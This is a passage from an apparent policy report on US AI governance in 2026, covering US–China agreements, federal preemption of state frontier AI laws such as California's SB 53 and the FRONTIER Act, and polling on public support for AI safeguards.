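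The most specific promise from Shenzhen is about military operations. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major one without a human involved. Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new promise would reduce one serious danger, but it does not cover a civilian model that escapes its developer or helps someone make a virus. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

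Small agreements look possible. For example, the two governments could warn each other about escaped agents without revealing how they train their models. A joint limit on training would be much harder, because each side would need to know that the other was not still training in an undeclared data center. Chips that report their location could help inspectors, but only while China relies on American chips. Amodei would accept a global pause that included China and that both sides could verify, but he thinks it is unlikely.

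Tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging, since Trump and Xi still reached some agreement when they met in Shenzhen three days after the new Commerce rule. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of "minimum", with a way to check compliance, would be a much better sign than another statement of shared interest.

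### What would settle the dispute

How long tests take is the easiest thing to find out. If Congress required testing, the responsible agency could publish how many days it held each model and whether testing delayed its release. A typical delay of two weeks would make it hard to argue that testing helps China, but a delay of six months would support the critics.

To find out how much distillation matters, American companies would have to shut out the Chinese developers who use it. If new Chinese models then fell from seven months behind to twelve, distillation had probably been important, and the United States could slow down somewhat more without losing its lead. But the government is tightening chip controls at the same time, so researchers would struggle to tell which change had caused the wider gap.

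Congress can't judge whether a smaller lead is more dangerous than weaker safety rules just by measuring the gap. It also needs to know how often American models escape or help attackers, how many of those cases a test would have caught, and how often attackers use Chinese models in ways that American defenders can't yet handle. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports would provide some of the information about American models. Intelligence agencies probably have some about Chinese models, but most of it is likely to be classified.

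## Whether federal rules should replace state laws

California, New York and Illinois already have laws that require AI companies to report dangerous accidents. The FRONTIER Act would require such reports nationally, but it would also stop states from imposing their own reporting duties. Lawyers call it *preemption* when federal law displaces state law. In August, Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that the fight over preemption could overshadow the federal rules themselves.

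Politicians on both sides of this debate say they want a national standard. In November 2025, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Maria Cantwell said in March 2026 that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", according to the newsletter AI Tech Brief. But a federal standard can be a *floor*, which lets states add stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which stops them from doing so.

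### One company under two laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models (Center Forward, 2026), and they must do so by the day of release. Congress could pass a weaker law that only required a developer to send its assessment to a federal agency, in confidence, within 90 days of release.

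If the federal law is a floor, the company has to obey both laws. It publishes its assessment on March 1 and sends a copy to the agency by May 30. People in Ohio can read the assessment too, since the company is unlikely to publish it only for Californians.

If the federal law is a ceiling, the company doesn't have to publish anything. The agency receives the assessment by May 30, but the public may never see it, and California can't penalize the company for keeping it private.

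Whether federal rules replace state laws matters much less where the federal rule is stricter. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, so Californians would lose little if the federal deadline replaced the state's.

Congress has in the past both left stricter state laws in place and overridden them. Its 1996 health insurance law let stricter state rules on medical privacy stand. In 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to get people's consent before sending them advertising by email. Weeks before it was due to take effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which replaced most of California's law and let companies send such email until the recipient objected.

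### The 99–1 vote

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Republicans put the ban in their budget bill, which could pass the Senate without 60 votes. The House Rules Committee defeated an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the ban, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

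Because a budget bill has to deal with money, Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of funding from a federal broadband program. A state that wanted the funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version that listed child safety laws among its exemptions. Cantwell said it did nothing to protect children and was "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in another Senate Commerce Committee release that the administration could still use broadband money "as a weapon against the states".

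Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Democrats mostly explained their votes as consumer protection. At an event in June, Cantwell had pointed to state and city laws that stop landlords from using AI to collude on rents. Blackburn spoke at the same event and thanked Cantwell for "pushing back on the proposed moratorium", according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript. Blackburn argued that states had to be free to protect their residents until Congress passed its own protections.

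The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he had lost, and by September he was again calling for an end to the "patchwork" of state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The ban senators rejected also put almost nothing in place of the state laws, so some of them might accept preemption in a law with real federal duties.

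### The executive order of December 2025

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). House members objected to a "sweeping moratorium" in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat. Republicans dropped the idea in December. John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

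Acting alone, Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. Cantwell said the order left consumers "without any protection", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025).

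The order could not repeal a state law. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier, who advised Vice President Al Gore on domestic policy, explains that courts presume state laws are valid unless Congress has clearly chosen to displace them. Congress has not done that for AI, so the task force has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

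Kevin Frazier made a constitutional argument for the administration's side in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025. He said that matters affecting the whole country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, and that states do not gain power over them just because Congress has not acted.

The Supreme Court has made that argument harder to win. In 2023 it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. A judge who followed that decision would probably not strike down SB 53 merely because it affects how companies behave outside California.

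The order did not stop states from legislating. Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier bill, SB 315, about five months later. In July 2026 the FRONTIER Act's sponsors still named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones they wanted to displace, which suggests that courts had not struck those laws down.

The White House has also used political pressure, including on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it considered too burdensome, and House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the request, according to the Daily Herald's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December.

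### What the bills would do to state laws

The proposals since 2025 differ in how many state laws they would displace and for how long.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What states would keep | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Laws that apply to everyone; criminal laws | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Laws that apply to everyone; rules on what happens after deployment | Three years |
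| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Laws that apply to everyone; rules for users; child protection; state purchasing | No end date |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

People who read the June draft disagreed about which state laws it would override. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law. Bullock thinks it would displace all three frontier laws and many others, because it defines "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Among the others, he includes a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sex. He also thinks some state laws on children's chatbots might be displaced, if a company could obey them only by changing how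 it trains a model.

Bullock bases this reading partly on another case about pigs. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to slaughterhouses. A federal meat law barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules, and the justices saw the sales ban as a way to impose one. California lost that case but won the one in 2023, largely because Congress had written a preemption clause for slaughterhouses but not for pigpens. A court would probably be just as suspicious if a state presented a rule about training AI as a rule about selling it.

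The FRONTIER Act's clause is much narrower but permanent. The U.S. House of Representatives text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three subject areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the sponsors are aiming at the three existing state laws, so by "new" they probably mean any duty beyond the federal ones. But California's lawyers could argue that a duty dating from 2025 is not new.

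In some cases the clause would remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones. For example, a rich laboratory that sold nothing would not need a safety plan or an outside examiner under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require either. The clause has no delayed start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement then, but federal examiners would probably not begin work until mid-2028.

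In return, state attorneys general who opted in could sue companies for breaking the federal rules. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so an administration that wanted to treat a company leniently could file its own suit and take over enforcement.

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Companies and states will need the full text, because a court's reading of a preemption clause can depend on a single word, such as "specifically" or "new".

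Cantwell has not proposed legislative text. None of the six headings in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) mentions state law. In January, she had said a blanket federal rule would not work if it ignored narrower state laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026).

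### The case for one rule

Supporters of preemption usually begin with the cost of complying with different state laws. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025 that these varying laws were "anti-innovation". A startup that sells hiring software in 20 states may need to pay a lawyer to check 20 sets of rules, while Google already employs lawyers who can do this.

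That is a good argument for replacing state laws on hiring software, but the FRONTIER Act would leave those laws alone. The laws it would displace apply to a few of the world's richest companies, and Bullock calls the transparency rules in the three states substantially identical. A company that complies in California has already done most of what New York requires. Preemption would save these companies more if states began to pass conflicting rules.

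Obernolte and Trahan stress that AI's dangers cross state lines. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in their June Bloomberg Government article. A virus designed with an AI model's help would spread from Texas to Oklahoma regardless of either state's laws. This is a strong reason to have a federal law, but not a reason to prefer a ceiling to a floor, because a floor would also protect people in every state.

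The better argument for a ceiling is that, without one, the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. If that state is California, about eight in nine Americans have no vote for the legislature that set the rule.

Federal agencies can also do this work better than states. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the AI companies choose and pay. Bullock expects those auditors to compete for business by being lenient. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with the law by publishing a safety plan that Bullock describes as cursory. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for plans and auditors, and it has decades of experience writing such rules.

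### The case for leaving states free

Three states have passed frontier safety laws since Congress held its first major hearing on the subject in 2023, and Congress has passed none. Bullock worries more about losing the laws that states would pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more dangerous, than about losing those three. If Congress blocked the later laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be stuck with the rules of 2026.

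State laws have also served as models for Congress. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and thinks their laws could be a blueprint for a federal one. Some of the transparency rules in the June draft come almost word for word from SB 53, according to Bullock. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium. If the moratorium had survived, California might never have passed a law it couldn't enforce, and Obernolte and Trahan would have had to start from something less tested.

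Some Republicans defend state authority too. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the newspaper that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections." Todd Young of Indiana takes a middle position. He wants a federal standard because AI is interstate commerce, but told Nextgov/FCW that Congress may have to make room for "narrow areas of state concern", such as laws on deepfakes.

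In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, 20 organizations urged Congress to set minimum federal standards and preserve states' right to go further. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Five people also signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's frontier AI law.

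At least two signers hold more flexible positions than the letter's. Public Knowledge supports the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent states from setting stricter rules in three areas. ARI has written that states should keep full authority "unless and until" Congress enacts and implements a strong framework, and that they should always be free to legislate outside national security matters such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. ARI could therefore accept preemption on those matters if the federal rules were strong enough and already in effect.

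### Preemption as the price of a safety law

Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium. According to Bullock, he then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state laws, and found Trahan after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed her. She accepted broad preemption, and he accepted federal duties for AI companies that the moratorium had not included.

Many advocates thought Trahan had given up too much. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Bullock called the draft's safety rules the best anyone had proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He said he could accept Congress displacing state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only if it created strong federal rules on the same subjects.

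The July bill comes close to that trade, and it won over some critics. Nat Purser, policy director at the auditing group AVERI, had criticized the June draft but welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", as quoted by Capitol Releases.

But each state law the sponsors leave in place makes the bill less useful to the Republicans whose votes they need. Cruz wants a federal standard to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), though the FRONTIER Act would remove only a small part of it. A Republican who cares mainly about startups could reasonably ask what his party would get for agreeing to audits and emergency orders.

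Democrats will face the same problem when they take over both chambers in January. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and they will need Trump's signature. He has been asking for a single national standard since 2025, so preemption is probably the most valuable thing they can offer him. In one respect they can also wait longer than he can, because the state laws stay in force if the talks fail. But California can't order the NSA to test a model, and without a federal law companies would still have no national duty to report an accident.

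The two sides could also bargain over timing. Congress could leave state audit laws in force until federal examiners start work, and let states pass new laws again if the Commerce Department never licenses any examiners. Companies would follow the state rules for a year or two longer, and states would not have to give up a working law for a federal program that might never start.

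## What voters think and whether framing changes it

American voters agree much more about wanting AI rules than about who should make them. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Neither side in the fight over preemption can claim that the public has asked for its solution, but overriding the states looks unpopular. It was the least popular proposal in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation.

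Most people want some kind of rules for AI. Politicians also need to know whether voters would keep that opinion after hearing the other side, and how much they care about it, since politicians can safely ignore an opinion that changes nobody's vote.

### How many people want safeguards

The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll taken on September 24–27, 2026, just before the White House accord. In it, 91 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74 percent who said it was very important. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

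"Guardrails" is vague, though, and Trump and Sanders could both have answered yes. Another Quinnipiac question is more useful because it describes a requirement and mentions a drawback. It found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Supporters could still disagree about who should write the standards and what should happen to a model that fails.

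When Quinnipiac also offered four views on how fast AI companies should move, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The 30 percent who wanted a stop are close to Sanders and Casar's position on a pause, and they are a large group for such a drastic step. But a ban seems less popular than testing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and likely voters in the AI Policy Institute poll preferred mandatory standards to either a ban or no regulation.

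The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

The same poll suggests which arguments for safeguards start with the most support. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Trump's case is stronger on the economy, because most adults also rated economic growth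 as highly important.

Many Americans take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Giella reported that about two-thirds of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted on September 16 that the poll followed warnings from industry figures, so respondents may have been more anxious than usual. In Quinnipiac's poll about ten days later, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38 percent were "very" concerned and the rest "somewhat".

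In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of people said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This result helps Romney and Warner, who talk mostly about attackers, more than it helps Sanders.

### How much voters care

*Salience* is how much attention and weight people give an issue, regardless of which side they take. Pollsters often try to measure it by asking how urgent or important something is. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

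Questions about whether an issue is urgent exaggerate how much it matters to voters, because people can call every issue urgent. A voter might say that AI, health care and inflation are all extremely urgent and then vote based only on inflation. Pollsters get a better measure by asking people to choose one issue from a list, or to name the country's biggest problem without prompting.

In NBC's exit polls from the November midterms, however, voters were most concerned with economics, according to Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*. Some of this economic concern is probably about AI. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. If an exit pollster asked him for his main issue, he might well say jobs, and the pollster would count him as an economic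 voter.

This makes it hard to judge Sanders's claim to CNN, quoted by Newsweek, that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Candidates can talk about an issue a great deal without voters basing their choice on it. Worry about AI may also influence a voter's choice even if the voter and the pollster describe the reason in other words.

### How the wording changes the answer

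Support for competing with China depends heavily on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important. In the AP-NORC poll that same week, just under half rated competition with China as an extremely or very important priority for the government. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and only two in ten chose advancing rapidly.

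These results are compatible. Most people would like the United States to lead, but far fewer would give up caution for it, so a senator can accurately say either that voters want to beat China or that they want safety first. The Fox question is the most relevant to a bill that might delay American companies because respondents had to choose between the two goals. But its options were two extremes, and a voter who picked caution might still object to a year-long pause.

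Poll results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent said the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. In September, AP-NORC also let respondents say they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Democrats who see AI as a winning issue may be counting on voters who would have chosen neither party if given the option.

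Comparing polls over time can mislead in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent of adults gave that answer in February 2026, before the Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face break-in. The similarity to AP-NORC's 64 percent in September may not mean that opinion held steady, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC results gave an opinion. If pressed to choose, some of Pew's undecided respondents would presumably have said "too quickly", which might have put Pew's figure above AP-NORC's.

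Repeating a question avoids this problem. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm, nearly the same as in March, so the summer's incidents don't seem to have changed that judgment much. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable this year after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults.

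The word "regulation" divides the parties much less when the subject is AI. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked what worried people more about regulating AI, and then what worried them more about government regulation of business in general. Democrats and Republicans were at most 9 points apart on AI and up to 40 points apart on business. Many Republican voters already think AI is different, though Republican politicians who support an AI bill may need to explain why it is.

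### Experiments on framing

Polls that differ in wording usually also differ in date and sample. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers can run a survey experiment, randomly assigning people to read different texts and comparing their answers.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

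Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (roughly 56 percent versus 44 percent). The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. People in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also favored government over company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Being on the left or the right made no difference in the combined results.

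The 56–44 split in the experiment was much closer than the result of Quinnipiac's poll, in which 81 percent said safety should come before innovation. This is partly because people in the experiment weighed several features at once, as voters do when they judge a real bill. The experiment shows that voters lean toward safety before anyone has tried to persuade them otherwise, but its proposals did not mention Trump, either party or competition with China, so it cannot show how voters would respond to a campaign against a particular bill.

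Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly. Most members of Congress belong to that group and spend a lot of time with others in it, so they may underestimate how much their constituents care about safety.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, a common complaint about arguments like Sanders's. In three studies with 10,800 people, published in 2025, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophes, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Sanders can therefore probably add human survival to his argument about jobs without weakening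 it. But the studies measured concern, which doesn't necessarily lead people to support a pause.

Warnings about jobs may persuade only some people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If that result holds generally, Hawley's speeches about automation would work best on people who know more about technology.

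The evidence is less clear on whether distrust of AI companies leads people to support regulation. In a 2023 survey of Americans, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The results may differ because Lundgren and Tallberg combined seven countries, or because of changes between 2023 and 2025. Both studies found more support for restrictions or safety rules among people who saw AI as risky. This suggests that a politician would do better to explain the danger than to attack the executives, though neither finding shows that a speech about risk would change anyone's mind.

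### What an endorsement could do

Most experiments on party endorsements concern issues other than AI, but they suggest that Trump could change many Republicans' views. In 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative policy on the same subject. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told was his. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

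Such endorsements could matter a lot for AI, because many voters have not thought about audits or computing thresholds and may look to politicians they trust. But Trump's own comments seem to have had limited effect so far. In an AP-NORC poll that began ten days after his "hoax" post, more than half of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast, though a single poll cannot show whether he had changed any minds.

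Researchers could test this directly without deceiving anyone, since Trump has spoken on both sides. They could show some Republicans his September attack on AI fears and others his November remark that he doesn't mind guardrails, then ask both groups about the FRONTIER Act. A similar test with statements by Sanders or Trahan would show whether Democratic support makes Republicans like a bill less.

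### What officials think and say

An older survey suggests that Republican officeholders can change their views quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

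The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes. The survey is weak evidence about Congress today because it did not include state or federal officials, the answers are more than three years old, and county commissioners face much less pressure from national party leaders and technology lobbyists than senators do. About half of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so their support for regulation may not have been very firm.

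National legislators in other countries tend to talk more about promoting AI than about restraining it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what politicians said about AI and work. Of the responses they proposed, 55 percent were about investment and adoption, 22 percent about regulation or restriction, 21 percent about training and 2 percent about compensating workers.

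Parties on the mainstream and radical right mostly supported AI adoption, while the radical left pushed hardest for restrictions. Hawley and Bannon don't fit this pattern. Parties in government were also more favorable to AI than parties in opposition. In the United States, Democrats may find it easier to call for restraint while a Republican president promotes the industry, and some might become more enthusiastic about AI if their party won the White House.

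The study covers only AI and work, so it does not show how legislators would vote on testing whether a model can design a virus. Speeches can also be a poor guide to votes. But AI and work took up less than 1 percent of speeches even in 2026, so AI's low salience may be a problem among politicians as well as voters.

### What the midterms showed

In the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, according to Giella. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities in exit polls opposed having a data center in their community. Giella also cites a Gallup figure of 70 percent opposed, with nearly half of all adults strongly opposed. Quinnipiac found that opposition rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September.

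These votes against local data centers do not necessarily show support for AI safety. Sanders called them "an unmistakable message" to Congress, but Claims Journal attributes the backlash to a surge in electricity prices, and people can want lower bills without having any view on frontier models. Someone could also vote against a local data center and be happy for a company to build it in another state, where it could train the same model.

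A ballot measure can also pass without being a high priority for voters. People who came to the polls because of inflation still voted on a question about data centers. When they chose a senator, they had to weigh AI alongside the economy, immigration, the war in Iran and their other concerns.

There is little evidence that AI safety itself changed many votes for Congress. Democrats had an advantage on almost every issue in NBC's exit polls, so AI isn't needed to explain their victory. Showing that AI safety made a difference would take an exit poll asking whether a candidate's position on it had affected people's votes, or a comparison of similar districts where only one candidate campaigned on it. Either method would have to separate safety from electricity prices and jobs.

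### Is opinion polarizing?

Democrats and Republicans already disagree about what to do about AI, but hardly at all about whether it is dangerous. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society.

| Opinion | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
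| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Government should regulate AI (local officials) | Hatz and colleagues, 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| Government should regulate AI (local officials) | Hatz and colleagues, 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 points |

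The 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of AI is large, but a majority in each gives the same answer. The partisan gap among local officials halved between 2022 and 2023, though it may have widened again since Trump returned to office. The first two results in the table came from different questions, so they are not evidence that the parties moved apart between July and September.

Opinion on AI so far appears less partisan than opinion on regulation in general, and there is no clear sign that the parties are moving further apart. Age may divide people as much as party does. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60, and in the December 2025 Fox poll, younger voters were more likely to want caution.

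Trump is the most obvious reason the parties could divide over AI safeguards, even if they still agree about the risks. According to Fortune, 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. If Democrats make AI part of their case against him, some Republicans may defend his position out of loyalty.

The best way to detect such a change is to ask similar samples the same questions before and after a political fight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a starting point. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and about as many in June and July, repeating the core questions and breaking down the answers by party. Both surveys came before Trump's "hoax" post and the Democratic victory. If another survey in 2027 found Republican support for safeguards falling while Democratic support held steady or rose, that would be good evidence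 of polarization. A fall in both parties would more likely mean that people had become less worried about AI.

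## Whether calling safeguards a priority helps pass a law

On November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. He wanted the party to spend the next two years on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety", and he asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" for regulating AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen, from Maryland, had put AI near the center of his campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). Schumer won on December 1, though 12 senators voted for Van Hollen, according to TIME's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026).

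Schumer has made AI a priority before. As majority leader in 2023, he held nine private forums where senators questioned Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and many of their critics. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the drafting of bills to committees. Biden was president and wanted safeguards, but Congress passed none. Even a majority leader's attention is not enough to pass a law, though it may improve the odds.

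### What priority status can change

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. In his account, a major change becomes likely when officials feel they must deal with a problem, specialists have already worked out a proposal, and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. Favorable politics might mean a new majority or a shift in the public mood. He called such a moment a *policy window*. It can close quickly if no proposal is ready, if attention moves elsewhere, or if people feel they have already dealt with the problem.

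Calling AI safety a priority mostly helps by showing officials that they can't ignore the problem. It doesn't settle what a bill should require or change who can veto it.

Calling AI safeguards a priority matters most when it comes from someone who controls the schedule. If opponents object at every stage, a single bill can take a week or more of the Senate's time, because the rules impose a waiting period before each vote to end debate and allow up to 30 more hours of debate after it. Only Schumer will be able to set aside that time for a bill, even if Sanders repeatedly calls AI an emergency.

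Calling safeguards a priority can also widen a coalition. Hawley worries about workers, Warner about attackers and Sanders about human survival, but all three can ask for a vote on AI safety before they agree on a bill. Asking publicly makes it a little harder for leaders to do nothing, because they have to explain why.

*The Limits of Party* (2020), by James Curry and Frances Lee, follows the priorities that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2018, and finds that the parties failed outright on about half. Priorities still did much better than ordinary bills, only a few percent of which become law, but this may be partly because leaders tend to choose priorities they think they can pass. When a majority party succeeded, it usually had substantial support from the minority.

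### How the label can backfire

In an earlier study, Frances Lee compared Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators split along party lines more often on the president's proposals than on others, including on subjects such as science and technology that don't usually divide left from right. She argues that this happens because the parties compete for power as well as over policy. A president's success helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to oppose a proposal it might otherwise accept.

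In 2026 the president is mainly known for opposing federal AI rules, so the effect may work in reverse. A Republican who votes for safeguards is also voting against Trump's position. Trump's endorsement of a bill would probably win over many Republicans and lose some Democrats who did not want to give him a victory.

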